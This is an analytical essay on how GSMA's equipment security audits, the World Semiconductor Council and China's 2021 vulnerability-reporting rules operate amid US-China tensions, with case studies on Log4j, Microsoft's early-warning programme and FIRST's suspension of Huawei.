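| Huawei | 27 | 6 | 21 | 0 |
| ZTE | 16 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Ericsson | 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
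| Nokia | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Samsung | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These totals reflect the effort companies put into submitting products more than how secure the products are. Huawei submitted each part of its core network separately and later submitted newer versions. The list shows only passes, so a reader cannot tell how many products failed at first.

The earliest evaluations came from CAICT, a research institute under MIIT, the Chinese industry ministry. A sceptical European regulator would not give much weight to its approval of a Chinese company. Both companies then went to foreign laboratories. CAICT evaluated and passed seven parts of ZTE's core network between January and March 2021, and in May the American laboratory Palindrome passed the same seven products in the same software version. The matching results do not show how thorough either evaluation was.

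Huawei went to laboratories in the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden instead, possibly because it was on the Entity List and ZTE was not.

### Updates and state pressure

Critics of the scheme point out that a laboratory examines one version of a product, but mobile equipment receives software updates throughout its life. Laboratories passed Huawei's 4G base station software in December 2020, June 2021, December 2022 and December 2023. For 18 months after the June 2021 evaluation, operators who installed updates could rely only on the process audit. The audit is meant to cover this gap, because a company with good procedures is less likely to introduce a flaw by accident.

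Good procedures help much less against a deliberate act. If the Chinese government ordered Huawei to weaken a network, the company could put the weakness into an update with a unique identifier and the right signatures. It could also use the remote access that makers often have for maintenance, or stop supplying spare parts. An auditor who visits in peacetime and reads the evidence the company provides cannot rule out any of this.

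Britain's experience suggests that even much deeper inspection would not settle whether a supplier's equipment is safe. Huawei paid for an evaluation centre in Oxfordshire, where staff with British security clearance examined its source code and a board led by a British intelligence official supervised their work. In 2019 the board reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering and said it could give only limited assurance that the risks were manageable. British officials did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei passed the GSMA audit a year later. Its engineering may have improved, but more likely the audit was less demanding, since it checked a company's procedures while the centre's staff studied the code.

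GSMA has never claimed that the scheme is enough by itself. Its *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2022) describes the scheme as something to use "alongside other mechanisms". The case for it is that most weaknesses are mistakes, which any attacker can exploit as easily in Ericsson's equipment as in Huawei's. One test that everyone recognises also saves makers from satisfying a different authority in every country, and GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS)* lists avoiding such regional splits as an advantage. Small operators probably gain the most, because they cannot afford their own laboratories.

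This reply is right about ordinary security, and a government that rejected the scheme would know less about its networks. But the reply does not answer the objection about the supplier, and GSMA could not answer it even with better tests. GSMA would have to judge whether Beijing might one day coerce a member company, while three companies that Beijing owns sit on GSMA's board. 5Gradar's *Huawei 5G kit passes first round of the GSMA's NESAS security audit* predicted that the 2020 result would change few political minds in Britain, partly because Huawei was a prominent GSMA member.

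### Governments that accept the tests and still exclude the maker

Germany has gone furthest in accepting the scheme. In 2022 its Federal Office for Information Security began issuing national certificates for 5G equipment based on NESAS. But in July 2024 the government and the country's operators agreed that, regardless of laboratory results, the operators would remove critical Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G core networks by the end of 2026 and the two vendors' management software from the rest of their 5G networks by the end of 2029.

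The European Union also treats the two questions separately. In 2021 the European Commission asked the EU's cybersecurity agency to prepare a 5G certification scheme, which drew on NESAS. The Commission's 2020 advice to member states had already listed restrictions on "high-risk" suppliers as its own measure. In 2023 the Commission said that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers, and in January 2026 it proposed a law that would require the removal of high-risk suppliers from mobile networks.

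Other governments decided without waiting for test results. Australia barred Huawei from 5G in 2018, before the scheme had produced any results. In July 2020 Britain ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because new American restrictions had made the supply of Huawei's chips uncertain. Sweden excluded Huawei and ZTE in October 2020, and Canada did the same in 2022. A Swedish laboratory, Atsec, passed nine Huawei products in 2023 and early 2024, although Swedish operators could not use them in new 5G networks.

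India chose a third course. It has its own security tests for telecoms equipment, and since 2021 it has required operators to buy from sources the government trusts. GSMA hoped a common test would prevent this kind of regional split.

Where governments leave the choice of supplier to operators, the results are still useful. An operator in the Gulf or Latin America can ask Huawei and Nokia for the same evidence and compare the two. It may also need evidence to show its regulator.

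### American measures and American members

The United States has restricted Chinese operators as well as Chinese equipment makers. In May 2019 the FCC refused China Mobile permission to offer phone services between the United States and other countries. It revoked China Telecom's American authorisation in October 2021 and China Unicom's in January 2022. In November 2022 it stopped approving new Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment for sale, and Congress has paid small operators to remove the equipment they already had from the two companies.

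In May 2025 the FCC also voted to stop recognising test laboratories controlled by the Chinese government. The rule covers the approvals electronic devices need for the American market, so it does not affect NESAS directly. But under the rule the FCC would not recognise a state laboratory like CAICT's, whose evaluations appear on GSMA's list.

These measures restrict what Chinese companies may sell or operate in the United States, but they do not bar Americans from sitting on a board with them, and the large American operators still do. AT&T and all three Chinese operators had seats on the GSMA board for 2021–22 and 2023–24, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA elects Jose Alvarez-Pallete as Chair, and Gopal Vittal as Deputy Chair*. Verizon has a seat on the current board and had one on the earlier board listed in Converge Digest's *GSMA elects board of directors*. Neither company has left or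 given up its seat, and no other large American operator has publicly withdrawn.

The one visible reduction is in the trade shows. In October 2025 GSMA and CTIA held a joint show in Las Vegas that drew about 1,900 people. In October 2026 the GSMA website lists shows in Barcelona, Kigali, Shanghai and Doha but none in Las Vegas. The Las Vegas audience was less than a fiftieth the size of Barcelona's, which is enough to explain the change without any dispute over China.

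American operators have practical reasons to stay in GSMA. Its largest working group, with 723 member companies, deals with the agreements that let customers use their phones on foreign networks. An American operator that left would still need such agreements with Chinese and European operators, but would have less say in the standard terms. Relations may still get worse, and in March 2026 GSMA warned that geopolitics could split global mobile standards, TechCentral reported. For now, AT&T and Verizon can disagree in public through CTIA, so they can remain in GSMA without endorsing what it says about Chinese suppliers.

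## World Semiconductor Council: can associations cooperate under export controls?

The World Semiconductor Council admits only industry associations, whereas GSMA's members are companies. The council's six members represent chipmakers in China, Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States, and companies take part as delegates of one of these associations. It has held its annual meeting in China twice since Washington blacklisted Huawei, and in 2025 the chairman of a blacklisted company ran the meeting.

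### How the council works

Each year one association hosts a meeting of senior executives from all six, and the leader of the host's delegation chairs it. Competition lawyers attend throughout. The members then approve a joint statement that a steering committee has prepared over the preceding months.

The associations submit the statement to the Governments/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors (GAMS), where officials from the same six places meet each autumn. The council works by consensus, so any one association can keep a sentence out of the statement. The council has no power over tariffs or subsidies and has to persuade the officials, so a new member needs its government's backing. An official of the US association made this point to Tech Monitor while China's membership was under negotiation.

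### From a US-Japan dispute to Chinese membership

The council grew out of a trade dispute between the United States and Japan. In the 1980s American chipmakers accused Japanese rivals of selling below cost abroad and keeping foreign companies out of Japan's market, and in 1986 the two governments signed an agreement covering both complaints. When the arrangement ended in 1996, the two industries decided they needed a forum with more members, according to *第30回世界半導体会議（WSC）の開催結果について* (2026), a release from JEITA, Japan's electronics industry association. European and South Korean chipmakers joined them for the first meeting, in Hawaii in April 1997.

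A year later the council offered associate membership to the Taiwanese and Chinese associations, provided their governments formally committed to eliminating chip tariffs (Semiconductor Digest, *WSC opens membership to Taiwan and China*, 1998). An association may still join only if its government has eliminated these tariffs or promised to do so quickly, according to the US Trade Representative's page *Semiconductors*.

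Taiwan's association was a member by 1999, but China's did not join until 2006. The main obstacle was value-added tax rather than tariffs, since China joined the World Trade Organization's Information Technology Agreement, which abolishes duties on chips, in 2003. A policy of 2000 capped Chinese chipmakers' effective VAT burden at 3 per cent, while imported chips were taxed at 17 per cent. The council and the US association complained in 2003, the US government took the matter to the WTO in 2004, and China dropped the policy that year.

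Press reports from June 2006 differ on whether China had joined the council. UPI (2006) called it a full member, while Semiconductor Digest (2006) reported only that the China Semiconductor Industry Association (CSIA) had applied. *Group set to join world council* (Liu, 2006) described a memorandum, signed in Beijing on 15 June, that invited CSIA to apply and still needed the Chinese government's approval. Liu's account is the most detailed, so membership probably took effect after the signing.

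### Blacklisted companies at the table

The council met in Xiamen on 23 May 2019, a week after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List. Huawei had already suspended its JEDEC membership. Zhao Haijun of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, chaired the meeting, and Keith Jackson of ON Semiconductor led the American delegation. The joint statement (World Semiconductor Council, 2019) covered subjects including tariffs, subsidies, patents and encryption, but did not mention Huawei or export controls. Jackson came closest when he spoke of "global trade tensions on the rise" in the US association's press release, as Semiconductor Digest (2019) reported.

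Chinese companies on the list have since held more prominent positions. BIS added SMIC in December 2020. The following March, the Taipei Times reported that SMIC's chairman, Zhou Zixue, headed CSIA and that Xu Zhijun, a deputy chairman of Huawei, sat on its board.

BIS added Yangtze Memory, China's leading maker of flash memory, to its Entity List in December 2022. In May 2025 the company's chairman, Nanxiang Chen, chaired the council's meeting in Qingdao because he led CSIA, that year's host. David Goeckeler, the chief executive of SanDisk, which also makes flash memory, led the American delegation. Goeckeler would probably have needed a licence to tell Chen about an unpublished way of stacking memory cells, but not to discuss customs codes or water recycling. The council did not have to decide whether to keep Yangtze Memory as a member, because its Chinese member is CSIA, which is not on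 the list and chooses its own leaders.

The other associations therefore have little say over whom they meet. In the Wi-Fi Alliance, by contrast, the staff could limit what Huawei did without affecting any other Chinese company. If the American chipmakers had objected to Chen, their only obvious option would have been to stay away, and they would also have lost contact with the rest of the Chinese industry.

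### What the members wrote in Qingdao and Geneva

The statements of 2025 and 2026 cover nearly the same topics: the market, skills shortages, greenhouse gases, chemicals, water, workplace safety, patents, counterfeit chips, encryption, customs, subsidies and supply chains. Neither mentions export controls, the Entity List or any company's access to American technology. On trade in general, the World Semiconductor Council (2025) asked governments for "a more predictable trade environment" and quick solutions to "trade challenges", and in Geneva the World Semiconductor Council (2026) repeated the request word for word. Every delegation could sign this because a Chinese executive could take it to mean American controls on chipmaking equipment, while an American could take it to mean Chinese controls on minerals.

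The supply chain section of the Geneva statement does refer to vulnerabilities "in some cases exacerbated by government policies". But the statement attributes this observation to individual associations commenting on published reports, so it is unclear whether all six members endorsed it. JEITA's account of the same meeting is more explicit. It lists trade friction among the industry's problems and adds that the council is watching restrictive rules on imports and exports. The delegates evidently know that such rules matter to them, even if they leave them out of the joint statement.

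The council's statements call Taiwan "Chinese Taipei" and its association the "Semiconductor Industry Association in Chinese Taipei". They refer to "regions" instead of countries, and the officials' meeting uses the word "Authorities" in its name to avoid calling Taiwan's representatives a government. With this wording, Cliff Hou of TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, could lead a delegation in Geneva alongside the Chinese one. In Xiamen the members agreed that Taiwan's association would host the next meeting. A copy of the Xiamen statement marked as a draft gives the location as "Taipei, Taiwan".

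The statement's style suits a body whose members need to keep meeting. Erik Rein of Bosch, who chaired the Geneva meeting, said the members supported "a world where competition doesn't equate to confrontation", according to I-Connect007 (2026). But because of that style, officials who read the statement learn little about which policy the companies most want changed.

### The working group of 2021

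The Chinese and American associations once announced a group to discuss export controls. On 11 March 2021, CSIA said that ten chip companies from each country would meet twice a year to exchange information on export controls, supply chains, encryption and trade restrictions. *China, US semiconductor associations set up working group to build trust* (Zhang, 2021) reported that the announcement followed several rounds of talks. Investors hoped the announcement meant looser restrictions, and SMIC's shares rose by about a tenth in Hong Kong.

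According to Zhou's *US and China set up semiconductor working group to ease tension*, the China Semiconductor Industry Association (CSIA) expected the working group to develop policy proposals, but the US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) said it would share public information on general trade matters and would not deal with easing export controls. A person familiar with the group told Nikkei Asia that neither government was involved and that no policy recommendations were planned, according to KrASIA's *China and US chip industries come together to discuss trade*. Analysts who spoke to the South China Morning Post doubted that trade tensions would ease soon.

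Neither association appears to have announced that the group ever met. SIA had good reason to be cautious, because it represents companies that need export licences from Washington, and members of Congress could easily have attacked a joint proposal with an association led by SMIC's chairman. The group could discuss only public information, so its members could learn little from it that their lawyers could not tell them.

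The two associations have since criticised the controls separately. In February 2023, after reports that the Netherlands and Japan would join the United States in restricting Chinese chipmaking, CSIA objected to measures that it said could "destroy the ecology" of the global industry, according to TechNode's *China Semiconductor Industry Association says US sanctions could destroy industry* (2023). SIA has warned Washington against "overly broad" or "ambiguous" restrictions, as Butts reported in *American chip companies need access to China*. The complaints overlap, but not all of SIA's members lose from the controls. A company like SanDisk may gain if Yangtze Memory cannot buy the machines it needs.

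The council's ordinary work continued after CSIA's protest. Three weeks later, an SIA delegation flew to Xiamen for a steering committee meeting, its first trip to China since the pandemic began, as announced in EMSNow's *Meeting of Semiconductor Associations from Around the World*. Contact has also continued outside the council. In late 2025, SIA's president, John Neuffer, met the head of China's official trade promotion council to discuss cooperation and supply chains, according to Asia News Network's *China, US bolster semi-conductor cooperation in high-level talks* (2025).

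### Does the council survive because it decides little?

Export controls have not split the council, even though some of its work matters. The best example is its work on tariffs. Around 2005 the officials' meeting produced the *Agreement on Duty-Free Treatment of Multi-Chip Integrated Circuits (MCPs)*, which cut duties to zero on packages containing several chips. Each party had to make the cut on a "most-favoured-nation" basis, so it applied to imports from any WTO member. The council also lobbied for the 2015 expansion of the Information Technology Agreement, which covers newer kinds of chip. Other technology industries wanted that expansion too, so the council can claim only part of the credit.

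These successes date from a time when the main governments were still cutting tariffs together. More recently, the members have agreed on a position but failed to get the outcome they wanted. WTO countries had long promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, which chip companies rely on to send designs between factories. The council warned in Qingdao that the promise might lapse, and it did after a WTO conference in Cameroon in March 2026.

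The council has had a modest result on encryption. In 2013 its members drew up principles calling for open procedures, international standards and equal treatment of foreign products. Foreign companies had wanted access for years to the working group that writes cryptography standards within TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. In 2025 the council reported that some non-Chinese companies had recently become members of the group. China had its own reasons to admit them, including the 2019 law that opened technical committees to foreign companies, so it's hard to say how much the council's persistence contributed. Still, the Chinese association signed a text praising a change in Chinese practice that the council had requested for years.

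The environmental targets have become easier. They cover perfluorinated compounds (PFCs), powerful greenhouse gases that factories use to etch chips and clean equipment. In 1999 the members promised to cut total emissions by at least 10 per cent by 2010, and they cut them by 32 per cent. CSIA joined the next target, which was to cut emissions per square centimetre of silicon by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2020. By 2018 emissions per square centimetre had fallen by 18 per cent but were rising again, and total emissions were 18 per cent above the 2010 level because the industry had grown.

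The council has promised a "reduction rate" of 85 per cent for 2030, compared with 82.6 per cent in 2022. If this is the share of the gas that factories keep from escaping, the share that escapes would fall from 17.4 to 15 per cent, but total emissions would still rise if the industry used over 16 per cent more gas. The council's commitment to report its progress has also become vaguer. In Qingdao it said that it "will periodically publish" its progress, and in Geneva that it "aims to share" it. The figures combine all six regions, so outsiders cannot tell whether factories in China, or in any other region, are contributing to the reduction.

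Subsidies are a harder test of cooperation than any of these, because the members' interests conflict. In 2017 the officials adopted guidelines drafted by the council, under which government support should be transparent and follow market principles. The associations and governments then examined 42 support programmes in two rounds and started on 12 more in 2023. Few industries disclose so much to foreign competitors, and the exchange filled some of the gaps in what governments report to the WTO.

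In Qingdao, where Chen chaired the meeting, the associations went further and agreed on two draft principles. Under the first, governments should report every transfer of public money to chip projects, including tax credits and money channelled through private bodies. Under the second, recipients should put up equivalent or substantial funds of their own. The wording seems broad enough to cover both China's state-backed chip funds and the American tax credit for new factories. The principles needed the governments' agreement, and the members asked the officials for guidance.

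A year later in Geneva, the council did not mention the draft principles. It noted that the officials had shown no intention of holding their usual subsidy workshop in 2026, and that governments understood the scope of "regional support" differently. It asked whether the governments wanted to finish the third round, start a fourth or continue informally, and concluded that only they could resolve the difficulty. So the associations were willing to decide more on subsidies than their governments would accept. The officials are due to meet in Sapporo this month, and CSIA will host the council's next meeting in Shanghai in May 2027.

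## China's vulnerability rules: can members share software flaws?

Companies that warn each other about software flaws need to keep those flaws secret from one another's governments, at least until a fix is ready. China's 48-hour reporting rule makes that difficult for some members. Members of the World Semiconductor Council rarely need such secrecy because they publish their agreements.

### How coordinated disclosure works

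Most security researchers follow a routine called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maker of the product in private. The maker checks the report and writes a repair, or patch, and the two agree on a release date. The public, including attackers, first learns about the flaw on that date, so users need to install the patch quickly. An international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, describes the routine, and Huawei states on its website that its product security team follows it.

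The routine is harder to follow when several companies build the same component into their products. They all need time to prepare, so the finder warns them together and asks them to keep quiet until a common date. Suppose a European engineer finds a flaw in an encryption library and warns ten makers, planning to publish after 30 days. If one of them has to report to its government within two days, officials will know about the flaw for the remaining 28 days, while customers of all ten makers are still exposed. The other nine makers have to trust that government as well as the company.

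### What the 2021 provisions require

MIIT, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued the provisions together in July 2021. They apply to makers of hardware and software, to network operators, and to anyone who looks for flaws or publishes them.

| Article | Who it covers | Required or forbidden | Encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Everyone | No exploiting flaws to endanger security; no unlawful collecting, selling or publishing of them | |
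| 5 | Makers, operators and platforms that collect flaws | Keep a channel open for reports and store the logs for six months | |
| 6 | Everyone | | Tell makers about flaws in their products |
| 7 | Makers | Check and repair flaws, tell the suppliers of faulty components, report to MIIT within two days, tell users | Reward people who report flaws |
| 8 | Network operators | Check and repair flaws in their own systems | |
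| 9 | People and companies that find or publish flaws | No publishing before a repair exists; no passing unpublished flaws abroad, except to the maker | |
| 10 | Platforms that collect flaws | Register with MIIT | Send flaws to four government databases |

The two-day reporting limit in Article 7 attracted the most criticism. An earlier draft, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form* (2019), allowed five days. That draft also worried foreign companies because it set deadlines for repairs. In a letter to the Chinese authorities, the trade association DigitalEurope (2019) argued that these deadlines would force makers to repair flaws in the order they arrived instead of starting with the most dangerous. The final text shortened the reporting limit but requires only that repairs be timely.

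A maker that refuses to comply, or whose failure causes serious harm, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, according to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), a commentary by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. The upper limit was worth about $77,000 at the time, a trivial sum for a company like Huawei. Managers can also be fined up to 100,000 yuan.

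Much of Article 9 resembles good practice elsewhere. Western researchers also normally wait for a patch, and many would agree that nobody should exaggerate a flaw or use it for extortion. But a Chinese researcher who thinks the public needs to know before a patch is ready must assess the case with the maker and report to MIIT and the police ministry, which then control publication. Researchers also need the police ministry's approval to publish flaws during major national events.

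The ban on passing unpublished flaws abroad matters most to industry bodies. A Chinese security company that finds a flaw in an American router may tell the router's maker, but not a forum of foreign security teams. In *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, the American security expert Bruce Schneier (2021) wrote that this clause "just blocks the cyber-arms trade", since researchers can still warn foreign makers. He was right about cases where one finder reports to one maker, but the clause does much more harm to group warnings, because other makers and the companies that defend users also need to know.

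A Chinese member can still tell foreign colleagues about published flaws and how to repair them. It can probably share samples of malicious software and the internet addresses that attackers use, because the provisions deal with flaws in products. It can also warn its foreign customers about flaws in its own products. It can receive a confidential warning from abroad, but if the flaw affects something it makes, it has two days to inform MIIT.

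### The Log4j case

Log4j is a free program that records what other software does. Companies around the world had built it into their products, often without keeping track of where. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, the computing business of the Chinese company Alibaba, found that an attacker could take over a machine by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text. The US Homeland Security official Rob Silvers later called the flaw one of the most serious software vulnerabilities in history.

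- **1 September 2021.** The provisions take effect.
- **24 November.** Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud emails the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit organisation that maintains Log4j.
- **9 December.** The flaw becomes public. A third party tells MIIT about it the same day, according to a Reuters report cited in ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*.
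- **13 December.** Alibaba itself reports the flaw to MIIT, according to the Chinese government.
- **22 December.** Chinese media report that MIIT has suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information on cyber threats.

Beijing gave the date of 13 December to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and industry experts that investigated the incident, CBS News reported. The board found no evidence that the Chinese government knew of the flaw before it became public, according to CyberScoop's *DHS Cyber Safety Review Board found no evidence China knew of Log4j*. If Alibaba had reported within two days of telling Apache, MIIT would have known by 26 November, 13 days before the public did.

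Whether Alibaba had broken the rule is less clear. Article 7 obliges makers to report flaws in their own products, and Apache made Log4j. Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese authorities suspend deal with Alibaba for failing to report Log4j flaw* describes the rule this narrowly. On that reading, Alibaba's engineer did what Article 6 encourages.

But a company that builds Log4j into its own services also has a flaw in its own product. The law firm Garrigues reads the provisions as requiring such a company to tell the component's supplier immediately and MIIT within two days. On that reading, Alibaba Cloud would have met the first requirement but missed the MIIT deadline by more than two weeks. This reading fits the text better, provided Alibaba Cloud used Log4j in what it sold, as most large cloud companies did. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) go further in *Sleight of hand*, saying that researchers apparently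 have to report flaws in anyone's software. But their evidence is the action against Alibaba, which does not show which reading MIIT had in mind.

MIIT did not have to settle the question, because it suspended a partnership instead of imposing a fine. It published no statement, and the news came from the 21st Century Business Herald, a Chinese newspaper. South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug* relayed the report and noted that losing the ministry's support could hurt Alibaba Cloud's business. Alibaba, which owns the Post, did not answer its questions. The next day Alibaba Cloud said that its engineer had followed industry practice by emailing Apache and the company had not realised early on how serious the flaw was. It promised to improve its compliance and did not challenge MIIT's reading of the rules.

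After that, Chinese companies had little reason to read the rule narrowly, since they could avoid trouble by reporting to MIIT when in doubt. Legal guides have since described a wider duty. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* applies the two-day limit to network operators, which include almost every company with a large online service, whereas Duan and Xie had applied it to makers. A regulation on network data from the State Council, China's cabinet, *网络数据安全管理条例* (2024), took effect in January 2025 and requires companies that process data to report a flaw in their products within 24 hours if it endangers national security or the public interest.

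### How reports could reach state security

The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, was not one of the agencies that issued the provisions. Cary and Del Rosso traced vulnerability reports to the MSS through other agencies' databases.

MIIT does not publish the flaws it receives. The provisions require it to pass them to the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC, the national team that responds to cyber attacks. CNCERT/CC shares the contents of its own database with partner organisations, which are supposed to use them to protect customers. The partners include the Beijing office of the MSS bureau that evaluates software security and Beijing Topsec, a Chinese military contractor connected to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem.

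There is also a more direct, voluntary route. Article 10 encourages finders to send flaws to four databases, and one of these belongs to the China Information Security Assessment Centre, which analysts identify as part of the MSS. Private companies can become official suppliers to this database if they meet a quota. A top-tier supplier must employ at least 20 researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. By 2023 the database had 151 suppliers. Cary and Del Rosso multiplied the quotas by the number of companies in each tier, and estimated that the MSS receives at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. These figures are based on what the companies have promised, and the database's public entries do not show how many flaws they deliver.

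The evidence gets weaker at each step between a company reporting a flaw and an attack that uses it. Under the rules, MIIT passes reports to CNCERT/CC, and CNCERT/CC's own documents show that an MSS office is among its partners. It is reasonable to infer that the office sees flaws reported under the 2021 provisions, but outsiders do not know how quickly, or whether CNCERT/CC holds some back. Foreigners cannot inspect MIIT's system, which admits only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number.

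The evidence that the MSS uses such flaws for hacking comes mainly from its own database and predates the provisions. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates and found that the database tended to publish serious flaws late, including some that Chinese hackers were exploiting at the time. The MSS altered the dates after Recorded Future published its analysis. In 2022 Microsoft reported that hackers based in China were using more zero-days (flaws that makers had not yet repaired) and called the provisions a "likely" cause. But the provisions had then been in effect for less than a year, and hackers can also find or buy flaws themselves.

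American official and industry publications tend to be more definite. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states as fact that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* claims that the rules give the state first access to zero-days. Neither claim is implausible, given what happened in 2017, but the second overstates the law, because Article 7 lets a company tell another maker before it tells MIIT.

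The reports could also help defenders if security companies can read them and program their products to detect an attack before a patch exists. Cary and Del Rosso accept that this would give China an advantage over the United States, where a security company often learns of a flaw only when attackers use it on its customers. They could not confirm that Chinese companies get such access. They also doubt that defence explains the two-day limit, because a government can do little with a report in the short time before a patch, which averaged nine days for flaws in the American system in 2018 and 2019.

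Katie Moussouris, a pioneer of programmes that pay researchers for finding flaws, told The Record (*Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*) that a government that gathers unpatched flaws in one place gives its enemies something to steal. Her objection applies even if the reports help defenders and Beijing never misuses them, and it would apply to Washington if it adopted a similar rule.

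### Do Chinese researchers still tell foreign makers?

Chinese researchers once dominated international hacking contests such as Pwn2Own, where participants win money for breaking into common products and the makers then repair the flaws. In 2017 the police ministry stopped the researchers from travelling to them. That year, the chief executive of the security company Qihoo 360 described software flaws as "important strategic resources" that should stay in China. Another company, Beijing Chaitin, told a journalist it would prioritize submitting flaws to the MSS database.

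American policy also caused some of the decline in reporting that critics blame on Beijing. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) found that Chinese researchers were a significant source of the world's flaw reports, and that reports from particular Chinese companies fell sharply after Washington put them on the Entity List. Cary and Del Rosso, who summarise the finding, point out that the listings came before China's reporting rules.

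There is little evidence for the period after 2021. One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it was receiving far fewer vulnerability reports from China. It was submitting flaws in its own products to MIIT, as the provisions required, but had received nothing in return about flaws that others had found in them.

The drop was larger in CNCERT/CC's public database. Between 2018 and 2020 it published a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations, but in 2022 it published ten. The new ban on publishing before a patch exists might explain a delay, but Cary and Del Rosso reason that if MIIT had been passing the reports to makers, the makers would have released patches and CNCERT/CC would have published the flaws soon afterwards. They conclude that at least some makers were not being told.

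This database records what a Chinese agency publishes, so it is only indirect evidence of what Chinese researchers tell foreign companies. An engineer reported the Log4j flaw nearly three months after the provisions took effect. The punishment his employer received may have discouraged others more than the provisions did, but researchers may also still be emailing foreign companies and now sending MIIT a copy. In that case, foreign companies would see no drop in reports, even though the Chinese government would be learning about each flaw before they could fix it.

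### Microsoft narrows its warnings

Microsoft has had to decide how much to tell Chinese companies about flaws in its products. Since 2008 its Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given security companies details of flaws shortly before Microsoft releases the patches. Antivirus makers can then block attacks on a flaw from the day it becomes public. Members sign an agreement not to leak the details or take part in attacks.

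In 2012 Microsoft removed a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPtech Technologies, after code for testing a Windows flaw leaked. In 2021, hackers whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state broke into Exchange email servers around the world. Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked information, but announced no finding against one.

The third episode led to a change in the programme. In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, to break into dozens of government agencies and companies. Microsoft blamed groups in China for at least some of the attacks. Several security experts suspected a leak from the programme, according to Reuters' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. Microsoft investigated but has not publicly named a company as the source.

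Microsoft nevertheless restricted its warnings that month. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025), the limits apply to members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments". These members no longer receive proof-of-concept code, which shows how to attack a flaw. Windows Central reported that they get a more general written description at the same time as the patch. About a dozen Chinese companies were in the programme.

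The restriction is worse for Chinese customers, because their security companies now have to start work on the same day as attackers. But it directly addresses the conflict between the programme's rules and Chinese law. A member that learned of a flaw five days before the patch might have felt obliged to tell MIIT three days before it, especially after what happened to Alibaba. If the member learns of the flaw on the day of the patch, its report to MIIT contains almost nothing that is not already public. Microsoft also did not have to prove that any member had leaked, or expel companies that had done nothing wrong.

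The programme's Chinese members had other links to the state. Beijing CyberKunlun, for example, also supplied flaws to the MSS database. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) exaggerates by presenting the change as cutting off Chinese access, because the members still receive descriptions. FDD is a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Beijing.

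### Huawei and FIRST

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) restricted a Chinese member for a different reason. FIRST's members are teams that handle cyber attacks at companies, universities and governments. In 2019 it had 492 teams in 92 countries, including teams from Cisco, Google, Apple and Alibaba, according to FierceTelecom and TechNode (2019). Huawei's product security team had joined in 2010.

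FIRST suspended Huawei in September 2019, several months after the standards bodies had acted. It said that it had taken legal advice on recent changes to American export rules and that it regretted the decision. Its executive director, Chris Gibson, said companies such as Huawei should be able to take part, and FIRST promised to work with Huawei and BIS on a solution. Meanwhile, Huawei lost access to the groups where members discuss threats and to an automated system for sharing information about malicious software. The Wall Street Journal reported that this could make it harder for Huawei to fix its own products.

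FIRST could not easily keep Huawei as a member with limited access, as the Wi-Fi Alliance had done, because confidential warnings are the main thing it offers. The suspension seems to have lasted. When TF-CSIRT, a European network of similar teams, last updated its entry for Huawei's team in November 2025, it still listed the team as having left FIRST on 2 September 2019. The entry may be out of date, but TF-CSIRT is unlikely to have missed a return for long, because it considered the team for accreditation in 2020 and again from 2023. It did not accept the team either time, and its directory gives no reasons. Huawei did become a full member of a network for African and Islamic countries in 2021.

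The 2024 export exemption does not cover most confidential warnings, but it would probably let Americans work with Huawei on FIRST's published standards, such as the scoring system companies use to rate how serious a flaw is.

FIRST's decision did little to address the risk that Chinese reporting law creates. It suspended one company because of American law but kept others, including Alibaba, that are subject to the same Chinese law. CNCERT/CC, which receives reports from MIIT, had joined FIRST in 2002.

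### What other governments ask for

The United States relies mainly on voluntary reporting. Nearly 300 organisations, including device makers and security companies, can give a flaw an official number and have it listed in a public database. Private researchers don't have to report to them. But American intelligence agencies also look for flaws, and officials from several agencies decide whether to tell the maker or keep a flaw secret for spying. The National Security Agency kept a Windows flaw secret for years before hackers stole its attack tool. Criminals used the tool in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Both governments keep some flaws for their own use. The American process covers flaws that the government finds or buys, while Chinese law also covers those that companies find in their own products.

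Japan's system is voluntary too. A 2017 rule from the economy ministry (METI), *ソフトウエア製品等の脆弱性関連情報に関する取扱規程*, only recommends what finders and makers should do. Finders report to a public agency, which works with makers on repairs. Without requiring anyone to report, this partnership received 19,859 reports of flaws in software and individual websites between July 2004 and December 2025, according to IPA's *情報システム等の脆弱性情報の取扱いに関する研究会* (2026).

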